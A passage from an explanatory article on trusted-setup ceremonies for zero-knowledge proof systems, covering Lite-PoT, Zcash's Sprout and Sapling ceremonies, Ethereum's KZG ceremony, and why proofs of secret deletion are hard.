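Each of these contributors received an activation code, the secret half of a signing key. The server used this code to match contributions to email addresses. Contributors waited in a queue for the previous person's file, ran one of the two programs, and uploaded the result. They then received hashes (short fingerprints) of the file they had been given and the file they had produced, which they could compare with the transcript on the ceremony's website. The whole transcript is public, so anyone can recompute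 the hashes and check that the final parameters include each contribution.

Someone who did all of this perfectly still had to trust strangers, because they had contributed only to phase 2. If all 80 of the phase 1 contributors had colluded, they would know τ, α and β. The phase 2 string contains a point that hides Z(τ)/δ, where Z is a public polynomial. Anyone who knows τ can divide out Z(τ) to get [1/δ]. If they also know α and β, they can then solve the verifier's equation for a false statement without learning δ. For Groth's system, the self-contribution argument therefore applies only to people who contribute to both phases. A Plonk user can get the same assurance from a single contribution. The zkLogin team mentions Plonk and Sonic as a possible future extension that would remove the circuit-specific setup.

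### Which string do the verifiers use?

An update protects people only if the verifiers adopt it. Suppose a cautious user of a payment system privately updates the string from (4, 16, 64) to (8, 64, 7). The rest of the network still checks payments against the old string. Anyone who knows that the old string's trapdoor is 4 can still forge coins that everyone else accepts, which lowers the value of all coins, including the cautious user's.

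The same thing happens with contributions to Perpetual Powers of Tau. In the survey by Wang and colleagues, 16 of the setups listed start from contribution 54. The exchange Loopring started from number 11, and the payment mixer Tornado Cash from number 30. Someone who made the 60th contribution can rely on it in zkLogin but not in any of these, which all start from earlier contributions, however careful that person was. Perpetual Powers of Tau is built on the curve BN254, so projects that use a different curve, such as Zcash with BLS12-381, can't use the string.

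Adopting an update doesn't undo earlier forgeries either. If a forged proof created coins under the old string, those coins are already in the ledger, and the update only prevents more of them. Switching also disrupts honest users. The commitment to X² + 3 hides 19 under τ = 4 but 67 under τ = 8, so everyone who holds a commitment has to make a new one, and a verifier with the new string will reject honest proofs made under the old one. Wang and his co-authors mention a proposal by Kerber and colleagues to build the updates into a blockchain's consensus protocol, the procedure its computers use to agree on a common record. The computers would then at least agree on which string is current.

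Most users arrive after the reference string is fixed. People have opened hundreds of thousands of zkLogin accounts, but just over a hundred outsiders contributed to phase 2 of its setup. Everyone else relies on at least one of those contributors, and at least one of the 80 before them, having been honest.

### Contributing without a coordinator

The coordinator may leave out even a person who arrives in time. The on-chain ceremony by Nikolaenko and colleagues prevents this, but it is expensive. Each multiplication of a curve point costs 6,000 gas, the unit in which Ethereum charges for computation, and the program needs about two multiplications for every power in the string.

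Ng and colleagues avoid most of this cost in Lite-PoT. Their program stores only a Merkle root, a single hash that fixes the whole list of points. Anyone can later prove that a point was on the list by supplying a short chain of hashes, about 15 for a list of 32,768 points. Suppose a contributor submits the malformed string (4, 16, 65). A challenger sends the program the first bad entry, the one before it, and their hash chains. The program uses pairings to check whether 16·4 equals 65. It doesn't, so the program goes back to the last valid string. This costs about $25 regardless of the string's length.

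They compared the cost of one contribution under the two designs, at the prices of November 2024.

| Powers in the string | Nikolaenko and colleagues | Lite-PoT |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 10.9 million gas ($806) | 3.3 million gas ($244) |
| 2,048 | 23.1 million gas ($1,707) | 3.9 million gas ($288) |
| 4,096 | 51.9 million gas ($3,836) | 5.3 million gas ($392) |
| 32,768 | 851 million gas ($62,904) | 25.4 million gas ($1,879) |

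Ethereum blocks were limited to 30 million gas at the time, which capped the older design at 2,048 powers, a sixteenth of Lite-PoT's maximum. Ng and his co-authors also call their updates 16 times more gas-efficient, but they measured savings ranging from about 3-fold for the shortest string to 33-fold for the longest.

Few people would pay $392, let alone $1,879, to add a secret to a string. Lite-PoT's operators make contributing affordable by combining many people's contributions into one update, which needs a proof of only three curve points however many people take part. If a hundred people share an update to a string of 4,096 powers, each pays about $4.

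But the operator can now leave people out, as a coordinator could. To detect this, each contributor makes a signing key, and the operator publishes a list of the batch's public keys, which must add up to a total recorded on the blockchain. This check alone is easy to cheat. If the honest contributor's public key is 7 and the operator's accomplice's is 5, the operator can list the keys as 7 and −2. They add up to 5, so the accomplice can sign for the whole batch alone, and the honest contributor sees their key on the list even though their secret is not in the string. Lite-PoT prevents this by requiring a signature from the owner of every listed key. Nobody can sign for the −2, because its secret key depends on the honest contributor's.

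With this protection in place, Ng and his co-authors proved a version of the self-contribution argument. If a contributor's inclusion check succeeds, an attacker who controls every operator and every other contributor cannot work out the trapdoor. The proof idealises the curve and the hash function, and assumes that somebody challenges every malformed string before the ceremony ends.

Other ways of removing the coordinator can give contributors a weaker guarantee. *Powers of Tau in Asynchrony* (2024), by Das, Xiang and Ren, describes a protocol that works even when messages arrive late and in any order. According to Ng and colleagues, it tolerates dishonesty in at most a third of the participants. An honest contributor therefore still has to trust most of the other participants.

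## How did Zcash run its first ceremonies?

Zcash limited its first setup to six people, who made the parameters for Sprout, the currency's first version, on 22 and 23 October 2016. The company behind Zcash kept the event secret until it was over. Anyone who bought a coin after the launch on 28 October had to assume that at least one of the six had been honest.

The six participants used the older kind of protocol, in which everyone commits to a secret at the start and stays until the end. The ceremony ran for about 27 hours, after a day of shopping and setting up.

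### The six participants

Zooko Wilcox, the company's chief executive, chose the other five. He gave three of them pseudonyms, which he used even with other participants. In Electric Coin Company's *The Design of the Ceremony*, he explains that he wanted to hide their identities from anyone who was eavesdropping or had already subverted another participant. The table lists the six in the order they took their turns.

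| Participant | Role outside the ceremony | Pseudonym |
|---|---|---|
| Andrew Miller | computer scientist, adviser to Zcash | none |
| Peter Van Valkenburgh | research director at Coin Center, a cryptocurrency policy group | none |
| Edward Snowden | NSA whistleblower | John Dobbertin, until April 2022 |
| Zooko Wilcox | head of the company | none |
| Derek Hinch | NCC Group, a security firm | Moses Spears, until 23 October 2016 |
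| Peter Todd | Bitcoin Core developer | Fabrice Renault, until 27 October 2016 |

Wilcox had secretly hired NCC Group, which ran its own share of the ceremony and tried to hack into an identical spare computer to see how hard it would be to steal a secret. Todd had criticised the plan in public, and Wilcox told him he could scrutinise it best by taking part.

The primary source for Dobbertin's identity is a press release, Zcash Media's *Edward Snowden revealed as John Dobbertin* (2022). According to the release, Snowden confirmed his role in an interview. It also quotes Wilcox, who recalls recruiting him. Zcash was about to adopt Halo, a proof system that needs no trusted setup, and Wilcox said this let the company reveal the ceremony's last secret. Locke (2022), in *Edward Snowden says he's the mystery man*, quotes Snowden as saying he was happy to help once he understood that the plan needed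 many people "in the hopes that just one of them might not be compromised". For the five and a half years before the disclosure, outsiders had to decide whether to rely on six people without knowing who one of them was.

### Which attack each precaution addressed

The participants bought new computers from shops they picked at short notice, so that an attacker wouldn't know which computers to tamper with in advance. Van Valkenburgh, in *Oct 21-23 Run of ZCASH Parameter Generation from DC Station*, describes choosing a branch of a computer store that same day and asking the salesperson to bring out two of the 13 identical machines in stock. His boss then picked one of the two. Buying this way makes it hard to target one buyer, but it doesn't protect against a manufacturer that puts a backdoor into every machine.

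Participants were instructed to remove the Wi-Fi and Bluetooth hardware and the hard drives from one computer, the compute node, before switching it on. Without radios, it could not receive an attack over the air or transmit the secret, and without drives it had no obvious place to keep a copy. The compute node never connected to any network. A second computer, the network node, exchanged files with the coordinator's server. Participants burned files to DVDs to carry them between the two machines. The three rounds took each participant roughly one hour, two hours, and 40 minutes, respectively.

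Electric Coin Company concedes that the DVDs gave attackers another way into the compute node, since a malicious file could exploit a bug in the drive's firmware. But the discs were write-once, so even an attacker who took over the node could not erase that file. If someone discovers such a bug years later, investigators can check the old discs for data that exploits it.

The organisers also linked all the messages in a chain of hashes, posted it on Twitter and the Internet Archive, and time-stamped it in the Bitcoin blockchain, so that nobody could change the record later without being noticed. Participants published the hashes of their own discs for comparison. Van Valkenburgh worked from handwritten notes, and two of his seven published strings don't match the official transcript. One disc's hash has a single wrong letter, and his commitment repeats five characters and has one letter in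 the wrong case. These are almost certainly copying errors, because a different file would have given a completely different hash.

If one participant had dropped out, the whole protocol would have stopped. The organisers held three rehearsals in which DVD drives and a network connection failed, and each time they changed the software so that a participant could recover.

Computers also leak information through radio waves, sound and changes in power use, and nearby attackers can sometimes use these side channels to reconstruct a secret. Van Valkenburgh removed his phone and laptops from the room for each computation. Todd wrote that he put his compute node in a cardboard box lined with aluminium foil and ran it in a rental car while driving around the interior of British Columbia. He reasoned that an eavesdropper could rent the hotel room next door but would find it hard to stay close to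 a moving car without showing up on his cameras. He had also booked a flight to one city and then bought a ticket to another at the airport counter.

He departed from the plan on the first evening because the SIM card in his anonymous phone ran out of credit. He uploaded his file through his normal phone instead, which would have revealed his location to anyone with access to the phone company's records.

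Switching a compute node off should have erased its secret, since the secret existed only in working memory. The participants destroyed hardware in case an attack had left a copy in some other chip. *Can This Man Build a Better Bitcoin?* (Hackett, 2017) describes a video of Wilcox in a wizard's hat, hitting his computer with a sledgehammer after his brother cut into it with an angle grinder. Van Valkenburgh cut up his memory chips with tinsnips and kept the rest of the machine. Todd blackened his components with a propane torch.

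However, nobody can check a burned computer for signs of a break-in. Todd therefore argued that some participants should destroy their machines while others preserved theirs for examination, and that the machines most likely to have been attacked should be preserved. He judged his own to be at low risk.

### The same software on every machine

All six compute nodes ran the same software from copies of the same disc. If someone had written the disc's random-number generator so that they could predict its output, they would have known all six secrets. The air gap and the foil would not have prevented this, because nothing would have needed to leave the machines. Participants typed in some randomness of their own, but a malicious program could have ignored it. Todd had raised this problem with Wilcox before the ceremony, and he wrote in his account that until someone audited the software, the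 event was "a bunch of crypto hocus pocus that means nothing".

This kind of audit depends on a deterministic build, which produces the same program from the same source code every time. Anyone can then repeat the build and check that the result matches the disc the participants used. After the ceremony, the company published its source code and a script for rebuilding the discs. The company said that the timestamps would differ but the contents should not.

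Todd was not satisfied and took down his account of the ceremony. He left a note saying that questions about the builds remained open and that the setup should not "be called a multi-party computation", which made his own part in it pointless. In a later talk, *Cryptographic hocus-pocus meaning nothing*, he explained that the build started from a ready-made Linux system containing hundreds of megabytes of compiled code that nobody could realistically inspect. It also used a compiler built on an unknown server and released only the day before. The script specified the "stable" version of this compiler instead of a numbered one, so anyone who repeated the build after the next release would get a different compiler and probably a different disc. People who tried to reproduce the build also ran into a broken download link.

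The company's script doesn't fully resolve this. A successful rebuild would show that the disc came from the published code, that Linux system and that compiler, but a backdoor in the Linux system or the compiler would reappear in the rebuilt disc. The secrecy around the event gives some protection against outsiders, because a stranger who tampered with a public Linux system would have needed to guess what would run on it, but none against the people who wrote the ceremony's software. Nobody has produced evidence of a backdoor, and Todd didn't claim to have found one.

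He went further than his evidence supports when he said he might now prefer a setup run by a single party who admits that it requires trust. Even with identical software, six people are better protected than one against bribery, burglary or a change of heart.

In November 2016, CoinDesk's *Zcash and the Art of Security Theater* reported Todd's estimate that he had a 50% to 90% chance of having finished without anyone compromising him. He reminded the reporter that only one of the six participants had to succeed. His estimate covers only his own station. The chance that at least one of the six succeeded also depends on whether their failures were independent, and Todd disputed that they were.

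### Security theatre and a hand-picked group

The phrase in CoinDesk's headline comes from the security expert Bruce Schneier, who used it for measures that mainly make people feel safer. Greg Slepak, who runs an email security firm, told CoinDesk that even if the ceremony had gone perfectly, everyone else would have to take six people's word for it.

Wilcox had already conceded this. He wrote that all six could have staged the whole event on video, "as a stage-magic trick", while secretly copying their shares. He said he had picked people he trusted never to do this, but that readers who didn't know them might need further safeguards. He promised to push for a feature that would let the public measure the total number of coins in existence. This would also reveal counterfeiting by other means. He had warned about that risk, and it proved real when a flaw was found in 2018.

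Until such a feature existed, Wilcox relied on what he called the "half-life of doubt". He argued that the longer the currency ran with a growing amount of money in it and no sign of a hack, the less reason there was to suspect one. But the lack of any sign is good evidence only if counterfeiting would be noticeable. Private payments hide their amounts, and a patient counterfeiter could have spent forged coins slowly enough to avoid attention.

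People also disagree about how much effort an attacker would have made. Todd compared the ceremony with the one that protects the internet's domain-name system, where a thief would struggle to turn a stolen key into money, whereas a thief with the Zcash secret could create money directly. Slepak worried most about intelligence agencies, because a government might attack for fear that another would do so first. Steve Ehrlich, a former US defence intelligence analyst, replied that this assumed Zcash would become globally significant, which he thought very doubtful. CoinDesk put its market value at $3.2 million two weeks after launch. It grew to almost $1 billion within a year, but if one participant had really deleted their secret, it was by then too late to attack, because a thief would have had to act before the currency existed, during a weekend that few people knew about.

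Bryan Ford, a computer scientist in Lausanne, objected to that secrecy in IEEE Spectrum's *The Crazy Security Behind the Birth of Zcash, the Inside Story*. He told Morgen Peck, the reporter Wilcox had invited to watch, that a sound design should need to hide only the participants' secrets, and that if the organisers thought otherwise, something was wrong. Wilcox replied that secrecy was not the main defence and that a leak of the code would not have been a disaster. Hiding the code gave attackers less time to prepare, but restricted the security review to a handful of people inside the company.

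### The reporter's phone

Peck spent the ceremony with Wilcox in a hotel room in Boulder, Colorado. On the first evening, they noticed an echo of his video call with Van Valkenburgh and found that her phone was playing the call's audio. She had not knowingly joined the call, and the list of participants didn't include her. When Wilcox muted his microphone, the phone played only Van Valkenburgh's voice. When he unmuted it, his own voice came through a fraction of a second late, as if it had travelled through a distant server, and then the echo stopped.

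An attacker who controlled the phone might have used its microphone to record sounds from the compute node. Peck asked Eran Tromer about this. Tromer works for the company but is also one of the researchers who first stole a decryption key by recording a laptop's noises. He thought it extremely unlikely that a phone several feet away could have captured anything useful, because modern computers make these noises at frequencies above the range of most phone microphones. His own attacks had also required sending the target specially chosen data to make it repeat its calculations, and here any such data would be on the DVDs.

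This is a good answer to the attacks Tromer had demonstrated, but a weaker one to unpublished methods. Todd had pointed out that an attacker could take a recording of the room made for innocent reasons and analyse it years later. Wilcox replied that an attacker, whatever the method, would have needed to succeed at all six places, and he told Peck that they were "so far from winning".

Peck handed over her phone, and a hacker in San Francisco found no explanation. When she published her article, the phone was on its way to a professional security firm. In his later talk, Todd complained that the promised forensic checks weren't happening and that the Zcash team had not answered his questions.

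### Open joining in 2017 and 2018

Zcash needed new parameters for its next version, Sapling, and switched to the two-phase protocol that lets people join and leave. In Electric Coin Company's *Completion of the Sapling MPC*, the organisers acknowledged that the original protocol had limited them to six people and that those six had not used "a wide diversity of individual countermeasures". Wilcox had told Peck almost the opposite in 2016, saying that each participant's freedom to choose their own precautions would force an attacker to design six different side-channel attacks. That variety would have helped against physical attacks, since spying on Todd's car and on Van Valkenburgh's bedroom would have taken quite different methods, but it gave no protection against a problem with the shared disc.

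Phase 1, called Powers of Tau, ran from November 2017 to April 2018. The non-profit Zcash Foundation hosted it, and people could join by writing to a public mailing list or to the coordinator. *Conclusion of the Powers of Tau Ceremony* (Bowe and Davies, 2018) reports that it received 87 contributions and produced a string for circuits of up to 2²¹ (about 2.1 million) multiplications. Most participants published an account of what they did. Hackett, a journalist with no special equipment, made the ninth contribution from his living room in Brooklyn. Others ran the program on the Hong Kong underground or in a granite-walled farmhouse outside London.

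Miller, one of the original six, made the best-known contribution with Ryan Pierce. According to Miller's mailing-list post, *Powers of Tau* (2018), they generated their randomness in a small plane 3,000 feet above the ground, using a Geiger counter and a piece of graphite from the Chernobyl reactor. Nobody can predict when a radioactive atom will decay, so the timing of the counter's clicks is a good source of random numbers. Miller joked about the choice, asking what could be better for disposing of "toxic waste" than the real thing. The graphite was harmless and gave off only a few times the normal background radiation, according to CoinDesk's *Latest Zcash Ceremony Used Chernobyl Waste*.

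Todd saw this as more theatre. Ordinary dice would have done as well, provided that the program used the numbers properly. Another participant, str4d, found that this was hard to check. *Powers of Tau Operational Writeup* describes how str4d ran the program twice, then chose at random which result to submit and which to reveal. Publishing the random input for the revealed run should have let other people repeat it and confirm that the program worked as described. But the program also mixed in randomness from the operating system, which str4d hadn't known, so the run couldn't be reproduced from the published input and the audit failed. Mixing the two sources is still sensible, because it protects users whose own input is poor.

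More importantly, participants no longer all depended on one program, a change made in direct response to Todd's main objection. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, wrote a separate version in another programming language, and several participants used it. A developer known as Devrandom devised a more trustworthy way to build the original. If the original program had a backdoor, one honest person running Valsorda's version on a clean computer would still have protected the string.

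Phase 2 produced the parameters for Sapling's own circuit. The company ran it from May to early August 2018 and received over 90 contributions. In its closing post, the company credits Valsorda's program to phase 1 and mentions no equivalent for phase 2. It also counts nearly 200 contributors, but this figure covers both phases and includes developers and reviewers. Participants published their accounts in various places, and according to the verification guide *How do I verify the Sapling MPC?*, nobody had collected them. Sapling's safety depends on at least one honest participant in each phase, among the 87 in phase 1 and the 90 or so in phase 2, but a sceptic could have contributed to both. In 2016, nobody outside the chosen six could contribute.

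## What did 141,416 contributions buy Ethereum?

Zcash's open ceremonies received about 90 contributions in each phase. Ethereum's ceremony in 2023 received 141,416, and the typical contributor spent a few minutes on a website. The Ethereum Foundation, a non-profit that supports the blockchain's development, organised it to make a powers-of-tau string for KZG commitments, so it became known as the KZG ceremony. A crowd of that size is very hard to bribe, but it gives much less protection against a bug in the website.

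### What the string is for

Many people use Ethereum through rollups, separate systems that process transactions and publish the data on Ethereum so others can check it. Publishing was expensive because Ethereum's computers had to store the data permanently. An upgrade called EIP-4844, or proto-danksharding, let rollups publish data more cheaply in packets called blobs, which the network keeps for only a limited time.

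A blob holds 4,096 numbers, which together describe a polynomial. The blockchain keeps a 48-byte KZG commitment to the polynomial, so programs can check claims about the data without storing it. *KZG Ceremony FAQs* explains that the organisers needed small commitments that were quick to verify, even inside a SNARK. A hash function or a transparent commitment scheme would have made it much harder to scale Ethereum as they planned.

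Anyone who learned τ could open a blob's commitment to a false value, as in the forged opening earlier, or make two different blobs with the same commitment. In the small example with τ = 4, the commitments to X² + 3 and X + 15 both hide 19, so an attacker could publish the first polynomial and later claim it was the second. The organisers warn that such an attacker could effectively break every service that depends on blob data. Blobs are public, unlike Zcash's private payments, so anyone who had saved a copy of a blob could spot a false claim about it, but a program that checks only the proof would accept the claim.

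### Four short strings

A blob holds 4,096 numbers, so Ethereum needed only the 4,096 powers from 1 to τ⁴⁰⁹⁵. The organiser Carl Beekhuizen explained in the Zero Knowledge podcast episode *Ethereum's KZG Ceremony with Trent & Carl* (2023) that one more power would have been unsafe. Some systems require a separate proof that a polynomial is no longer than allowed. Ethereum skips this proof because nobody has the extra power needed to commit to a longer polynomial.

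The ceremony produced four strings in parallel, with 4,096, 8,192, 16,384 and 32,768 powers, so that future upgrades could use the larger ones. Each string has its own secret τ, because with a shared τ the longer strings would have supplied the powers that must stay unknown for the shorter ones.

The four strings contain 61,440 powers, compared with more than 530 million in Perpetual Powers of Tau. Wang and colleagues give figures of 7.21 megabytes and three minutes per contributor. According to Beekhuizen, the calculation itself took 12 to 15 seconds in a browser, and some of the other programs finished in under a second on his machine. The ceremony had no phase 2 because a blob commitment doesn't involve a circuit. One honest contribution therefore protects all four strings, and unlike zkLogin's phase 2 contributors, the person who made it doesn't depend on an earlier group.

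Ethereum's organisers started from τ = 1 rather than from an existing string, although someone involved in the planning had expected to build on earlier setups, according to *Sharding multi-party computation ceremony*, a thread on Ethereum's research forum. Beekhuizen argued that a longer string would have included the extra powers Ethereum had to avoid. Kobi Gurkan, who was interviewing him and had helped run a ceremony himself, objected that the team could have shortened a longer string and added new contributions to it.

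Gurkan's objection is sound, because after one honest contribution to the shortened string, nobody could compute the extra powers of the new τ. Zcash's string from Sapling's phase 1 was also on the right curve, BLS12-381, so Ethereum could have kept the benefit of that string's 87 contributions. Beekhuizen largely agreed. He said the team had debated this for months, and starting from 1 was easier to defend because nobody would ask where the first numbers came from.

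### Taking a turn

Contributors signed in on the website with an Ethereum address or a GitHub account, typed some secret text and moved the cursor around the page. The browser added its own randomness. Contributors then waited in a lobby until the coordinating server, which the Foundation called the sequencer, picked them at random. The sequencer checked each contribution before picking the next person.

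People who didn't trust the website could use other software or write their own. The opening post in the forum thread had warned that if everyone used the same program, the setup would have the single point of failure it was meant to prevent. The Ethereum Foundation published a specification and, according to its *KZG Summoning Ceremony Timeline*, offered grants of up to $10,000 for new programs.

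The ceremony's closing record lists seven command-line programs and three browser versions. Two of the browser versions are releases of the same interface. The ten entries rely on only five libraries for the curve arithmetic, and four of the command-line programs use the same one, blst.

Two security firms audited the code. SECBIT Labs checked whether the cryptography followed the specification, and Sigma Prime's *KZG Powers Of Tau Ceremony Review* (2023) covers the sequencer and the website. Sigma Prime found 15 issues, one of them critical. The sequencer was supposed to reject a contribution of 0, which erases everyone's secrets. To do this, it compared the submitted bytes with the standard encoding of the curve's zero point. But it ignored decoding errors, so an invalid encoding of all zero bytes passed the check and then became the zero point. One malicious contributor could have ruined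 the strings this way. The developers fixed the bug, and Sigma Prime found no new problems when it retested the code.

### What the numbers bought

The ceremony ran for 208 days, from 13 January to 8 August 2023, and received a contribution about every two minutes on average. Of the 141,416 contributions, 132,021 (93.36%) came from people who signed in with an Ethereum address, and the other 9,395 from people who used GitHub.

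The long opening gave sceptics a chance to take part. Trent Van Epps, another organiser, told Zero Knowledge that this was a reason to hold a new ceremony even if another blockchain already had a suitable string. Most Ethereum users could not have contributed to the older one. The ceremony's size also helps people who missed it. The organisers suggest looking through the transcript for contributors you trust, and a longer list makes you more likely to find one.

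The number of contributors also makes bribery and coercion impractical. An attacker would have had to reach every contributor before their secret disappeared, and even the contributors didn't know when their turn would come, because the sequencer chose people at random. Most people who used the website could not have sold their secret without modifying the software to extract it. The attacker would also have had to keep everyone quiet. A determined government might have managed this with the six participants in Zcash's first ceremony.

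Participants also used a wide range of computers, operating systems and programs, so a stolen laptop or a flaw in one operating system could expose some of the secrets but not all.

The organisers wanted public legitimacy as well. In the Ethereum Foundation's January 2023 post *Announcing the KZG Ceremony*, they wrote that the ceremony's credibility, then and long into the future, depended on many contributions made in different ways. Van Epps compared a ceremony to how a blockchain's computers reach consensus, because a community has to agree that the string is legitimate. This benefit is real but separate from security, since people can trust a ceremony that has a bug or doubt a sound one carried out by five strangers.

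### What they did not buy

The Foundation's analysis found that many contributions came from linked addresses controlled by single entities, so the total is higher than the number of people who took part. It describes the sign-in rules as only "minor impediments" to contributing repeatedly, and advises against using the contributor list to decide who receives free tokens. Yet PSE's *Retrospective* (2025), by the Foundation team that built the website, reports "141,416 contributors". The draft wording for the site, in the Ethereum Foundation's *KZG Ceremony Content*, also said that signing in would ensure each visitor was "a unique human".

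Each repeat contribution still adds a secret, so it doesn't weaken the string. But only one person can contribute at a time, so repeat contributors take turns away from other people. When the organisers gave their interview, about 4,000 people were waiting in the lobby. At the ceremony's average pace, clearing that queue would have taken almost six days.

The Foundation used account history to limit repeat contributions. At first, an Ethereum address needed three transactions from before the ceremony. When general contributions resumed on 16 April, the requirement was 128, which the Foundation lowered in steps to 8 by the end of June. An honest newcomer with a new address could therefore not join that way. The sequencer also blocked accounts that contacted it too often, and the organisers cleared the blocklist four times because it included honest people.

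Contributors could not check whether the sequencer's draw was fair. Gurkan recalled that in the early Zcash ceremonies, someone whose request went unanswered could complain publicly on the mailing list. But in Ethereum's lobby of thousands, someone the server had quietly excluded would look much like someone who had been unlucky. Sigma Prime's task included checking that the software didn't exclude people by accident, but an audit of published code cannot show what a server ran for seven months. Nothing suggests that the Foundation excluded anyone on purpose.

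The large number of contributions gave the least protection against a fault in the website. The organisers recognised this and called a common bug that leaks everyone's randomness "a more realistic failure mode" than universal collusion. Bugs and collusion can also combine. If the website had leaked its visitors' secrets, an attacker would have needed to compromise only the people who used something else. The organisers were therefore too reassuring when they wrote in the launch post that breaking the ceremony would take either collusion by every participant or a bug in every program. The Foundation's record lists the programs but not how many people used each, so outsiders can't tell from it how many people contributed without the website.

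### The value of fourteen odd contributions

Once 100,000 people have used the website, another casual contribution through it adds almost no security. If the website works properly, at least one earlier contributor was almost certainly honest, and if it leaks every secret, it will leak the new one too. A contribution made with different software on a machine that never goes online is more useful, because its secret can stay safe even if the website is broken.

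From 1 to 16 April 2023, the Ethereum Foundation closed the ceremony to the public and gave 14 projects longer slots. The Foundation's *KZG special contributions* (2023) documents them. One team computed its contribution on a satellite. Another set off four pounds of explosive, used a seismograph to turn the tremor into random numbers, and then destroyed the storage media with a rifle. Others recorded a dog eating biscuits, lightning heard over the radio, and dice falling through a purpose-built tower. Many of them destroyed the memory cards or drives they had used.

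The exotic randomness matters less than the isolation and the software, as with the Chernobyl graphite in Zcash's ceremony. The software was not very diverse, since 12 of the 14 projects used the same Go program and curve library. But that program was separate from the main website, so a bug in one would not automatically have affected the other.

The two exceptions are especially valuable for this reason. DSRV Labs, a blockchain company, wrote a program entirely in JavaScript, ran it on an offline Raspberry Pi (a cheap single-board computer) and destroyed the memory card. Another developer wrote an iPhone app with its own curve library. If either program worked correctly and its secret didn't survive, the string is safe even if all the browser users and the other 12 projects failed.

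The best argument for also inviting the crowd is that outsiders can't verify this kind of care. A handful of experts could stage their precautions, or a government could coerce them all. The Foundation replies that the special contributors staked their reputations on detailed public records, which would be hard to fake in every case. Casual contributions took seconds to compute and did not weaken the careful ones, so Ethereum could use the crowd in case that reply is wrong and isolated machines in case the website was faulty. But since the website had already attracted tens of thousands of people, another independent program on an offline machine would have added more security than another 10,000 visitors.

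### How other ceremonies compare

Wang and colleagues call the KZG ceremony a model example of software diversity, although its browser contributions went against their advice to use offline machines. They say they found more than 40 ceremonies, but their table has 39 entries, which show that participation varies widely.

| Ceremony | Contributions | Data per contributor | Time | All transcripts public |
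|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum KZG | 141,416 | 7.21 MB | 3 minutes | yes |
| Unirep v2 | 5,347 | 41.8 MB | 2 minutes | no |
| Tornado Cash | 1,114 | 10.64 MB | 3 seconds | yes |
| Fractal Cash | 7 | 17.4 MB | 2 minutes | yes |
| Hermez | 6 | 92 GB | 9 hours | yes |
| DeGate | 5 | 370 GB | 14 hours | no |

A heavy workload could explain the low turnout at Hermez, an Ethereum rollup, as it could at DeGate. It can't explain the turnout at Fractal Cash, where only seven people contributed even though it took two minutes. Unirep, a system for anonymous reputations, received more than 5,000 contributions, each taking about the same time. Small files make mass participation possible, but people also have to hear about a ceremony and care about the result. With only five to seven participants, a sceptic has very few candidates for the one honest participant.

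The survey evaluates ceremonies on five properties. A ceremony should be available, which means it runs long enough for everyone to contribute and attackers cannot shut it down. It should be decentralised, with no coordinator who could exclude people, and open to anyone who wants to join. Its records should be persistent, so people can check or extend the result years later, and its procedures transparent enough for an outsider to write a compatible program. All the ceremonies in the survey relied on a coordinator, so none had all five properties. Ethereum's did well on persistence and transparency and was open to people with an established account, but it was not decentralised because it relied on a sequencer.

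For 15 of the survey's 39 entries, not all the transcripts are still publicly accessible. Ten of these entries carry an unexplained asterisk, so some transcripts may be incomplete rather than lost. One of the ten is Perpetual Powers of Tau, whose past files PSE says it still archives. Where a transcript is gone, contributors can't prove that the final string includes their secret.

The published transcript of the KZG ceremony is 242 megabytes, about 1.7 kilobytes per contribution, because verifiers need only the final strings and a short proof from each contributor. Keeping every intermediate file would have taken about a terabyte. Copies of the transcript are on GitHub and IPFS, a file-sharing network, and PSE plans to keep the ceremony's website running so that contributors can still look themselves up.

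## Can a participant prove that the secret was deleted?

Participants can't prove to anyone else that they deleted their secrets. Wang and colleagues explain that no general cryptographic proof of deletion is possible because people can copy digital data freely.

Suppose Alice and Bob both contribute to a ceremony. Alice deletes her secret. Bob first copies his onto a memory card, then does exactly what Alice does. The copy doesn't change any message he sends, and if a sceptic questions him afterward, he can answer as if it didn't exist. So if Alice would pass some test 99% of the time, Bob would too, and nobody could use a record of the ceremony to tell them apart.

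People can prove that they know a secret by doing something that requires it, such as answering the challenge in Schnorr's protocol. Not knowing a secret doesn't let anyone do anything extra, so there is no equivalent way to prove it. The proof that Alice publishes with her string shows that she had the secret when she made the proof, but not that she deleted it afterwards.

The argument assumes that Bob can copy his secret and that he can put the copy somewhere the sceptic doesn't control. The hiding place can be tiny, since a 256-bit secret takes up 32 bytes, or 64 characters on a slip of paper. Every attempt to prove deletion tries to remove one of these two assumptions.

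### Filling a device's memory

A device can prove that it has deleted a secret if the sceptic knows exactly how much memory it has and it cannot communicate with anything else. *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure* (Perito and Tsudik, 2010) describes such a proof for cheap wireless sensors that might contain malware. The verifier sends as many random bits as the device can hold, and the device sends them all back. Random bits can't be compressed, so a device that returns all of them has no room left for old data. For example, a device with eight bits of memory that kept a three-bit secret could store only five of the random bits. It would have to guess the other three, and would be right one time in eight.

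In a shorter version, the verifier asks only for a fingerprint of the random bits. The verifier sends a key after the bits, and the fingerprint depends on both. Without the key, the device could compute the fingerprint as the bits arrived instead of storing them. On a sensor with 644 kilobytes of memory, sending the random data took about 59 seconds and computing the fastest fingerprint took 28.

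To save time, the verifier can check a random tenth of the memory. Perito and Tsudik say this would have a 99.94% chance of finding malware that occupied 1% of the device, although their formula gives about 99.4%. Either figure is good enough for malware, but a ceremony secret would fit into one of the sensor's 5,120 memory blocks, and checking 512 blocks would have only a one-in-ten chance of finding it.

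The method assumes that the device has no added memory and gets no outside help during the test. Bursuc, Gil-Pons and colleagues relax the second condition in *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements*. Their verifier asks for random blocks of memory and times the replies, so that a distant accomplice would answer too late. In one of their protocols, the verifier sends a short seed, which the device expands to fill its memory. Bursuc and colleagues prove that this erases all but a small proportion of the old contents. For a ceremony, that proportion would have to be very small, because a 32-byte secret takes up only one part in 500 million of a laptop's 16 gigabytes of memory.

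Even a perfect erasure proof covers only what is on the device during the test. That is enough for a sensor's owner, who wants to know that the malware is gone from that sensor and doesn't mind if copies exist elsewhere. In a ceremony, copies elsewhere are the main worry, and Bob could have copied the secret to his memory card before the test began. To rule this out, the verifier would have to control the device and everything around it from the moment Bob generated his secret, and everyone who wasn't there would have to trust the verifier.

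### Hardware that keeps the secret from its owner

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected area of a processor where a program can run without the machine's owner reading its memory. The processor can produce an attestation, a signed report that contains a hash of the program it loaded. In a TEE, Bob could run a published program that draws a secret, updates the string and wipes the secret without showing it to him. Outsiders would then compare the hash in the report with the hash of the published program. If the hardware worked as intended, Bob could not have copied the secret.

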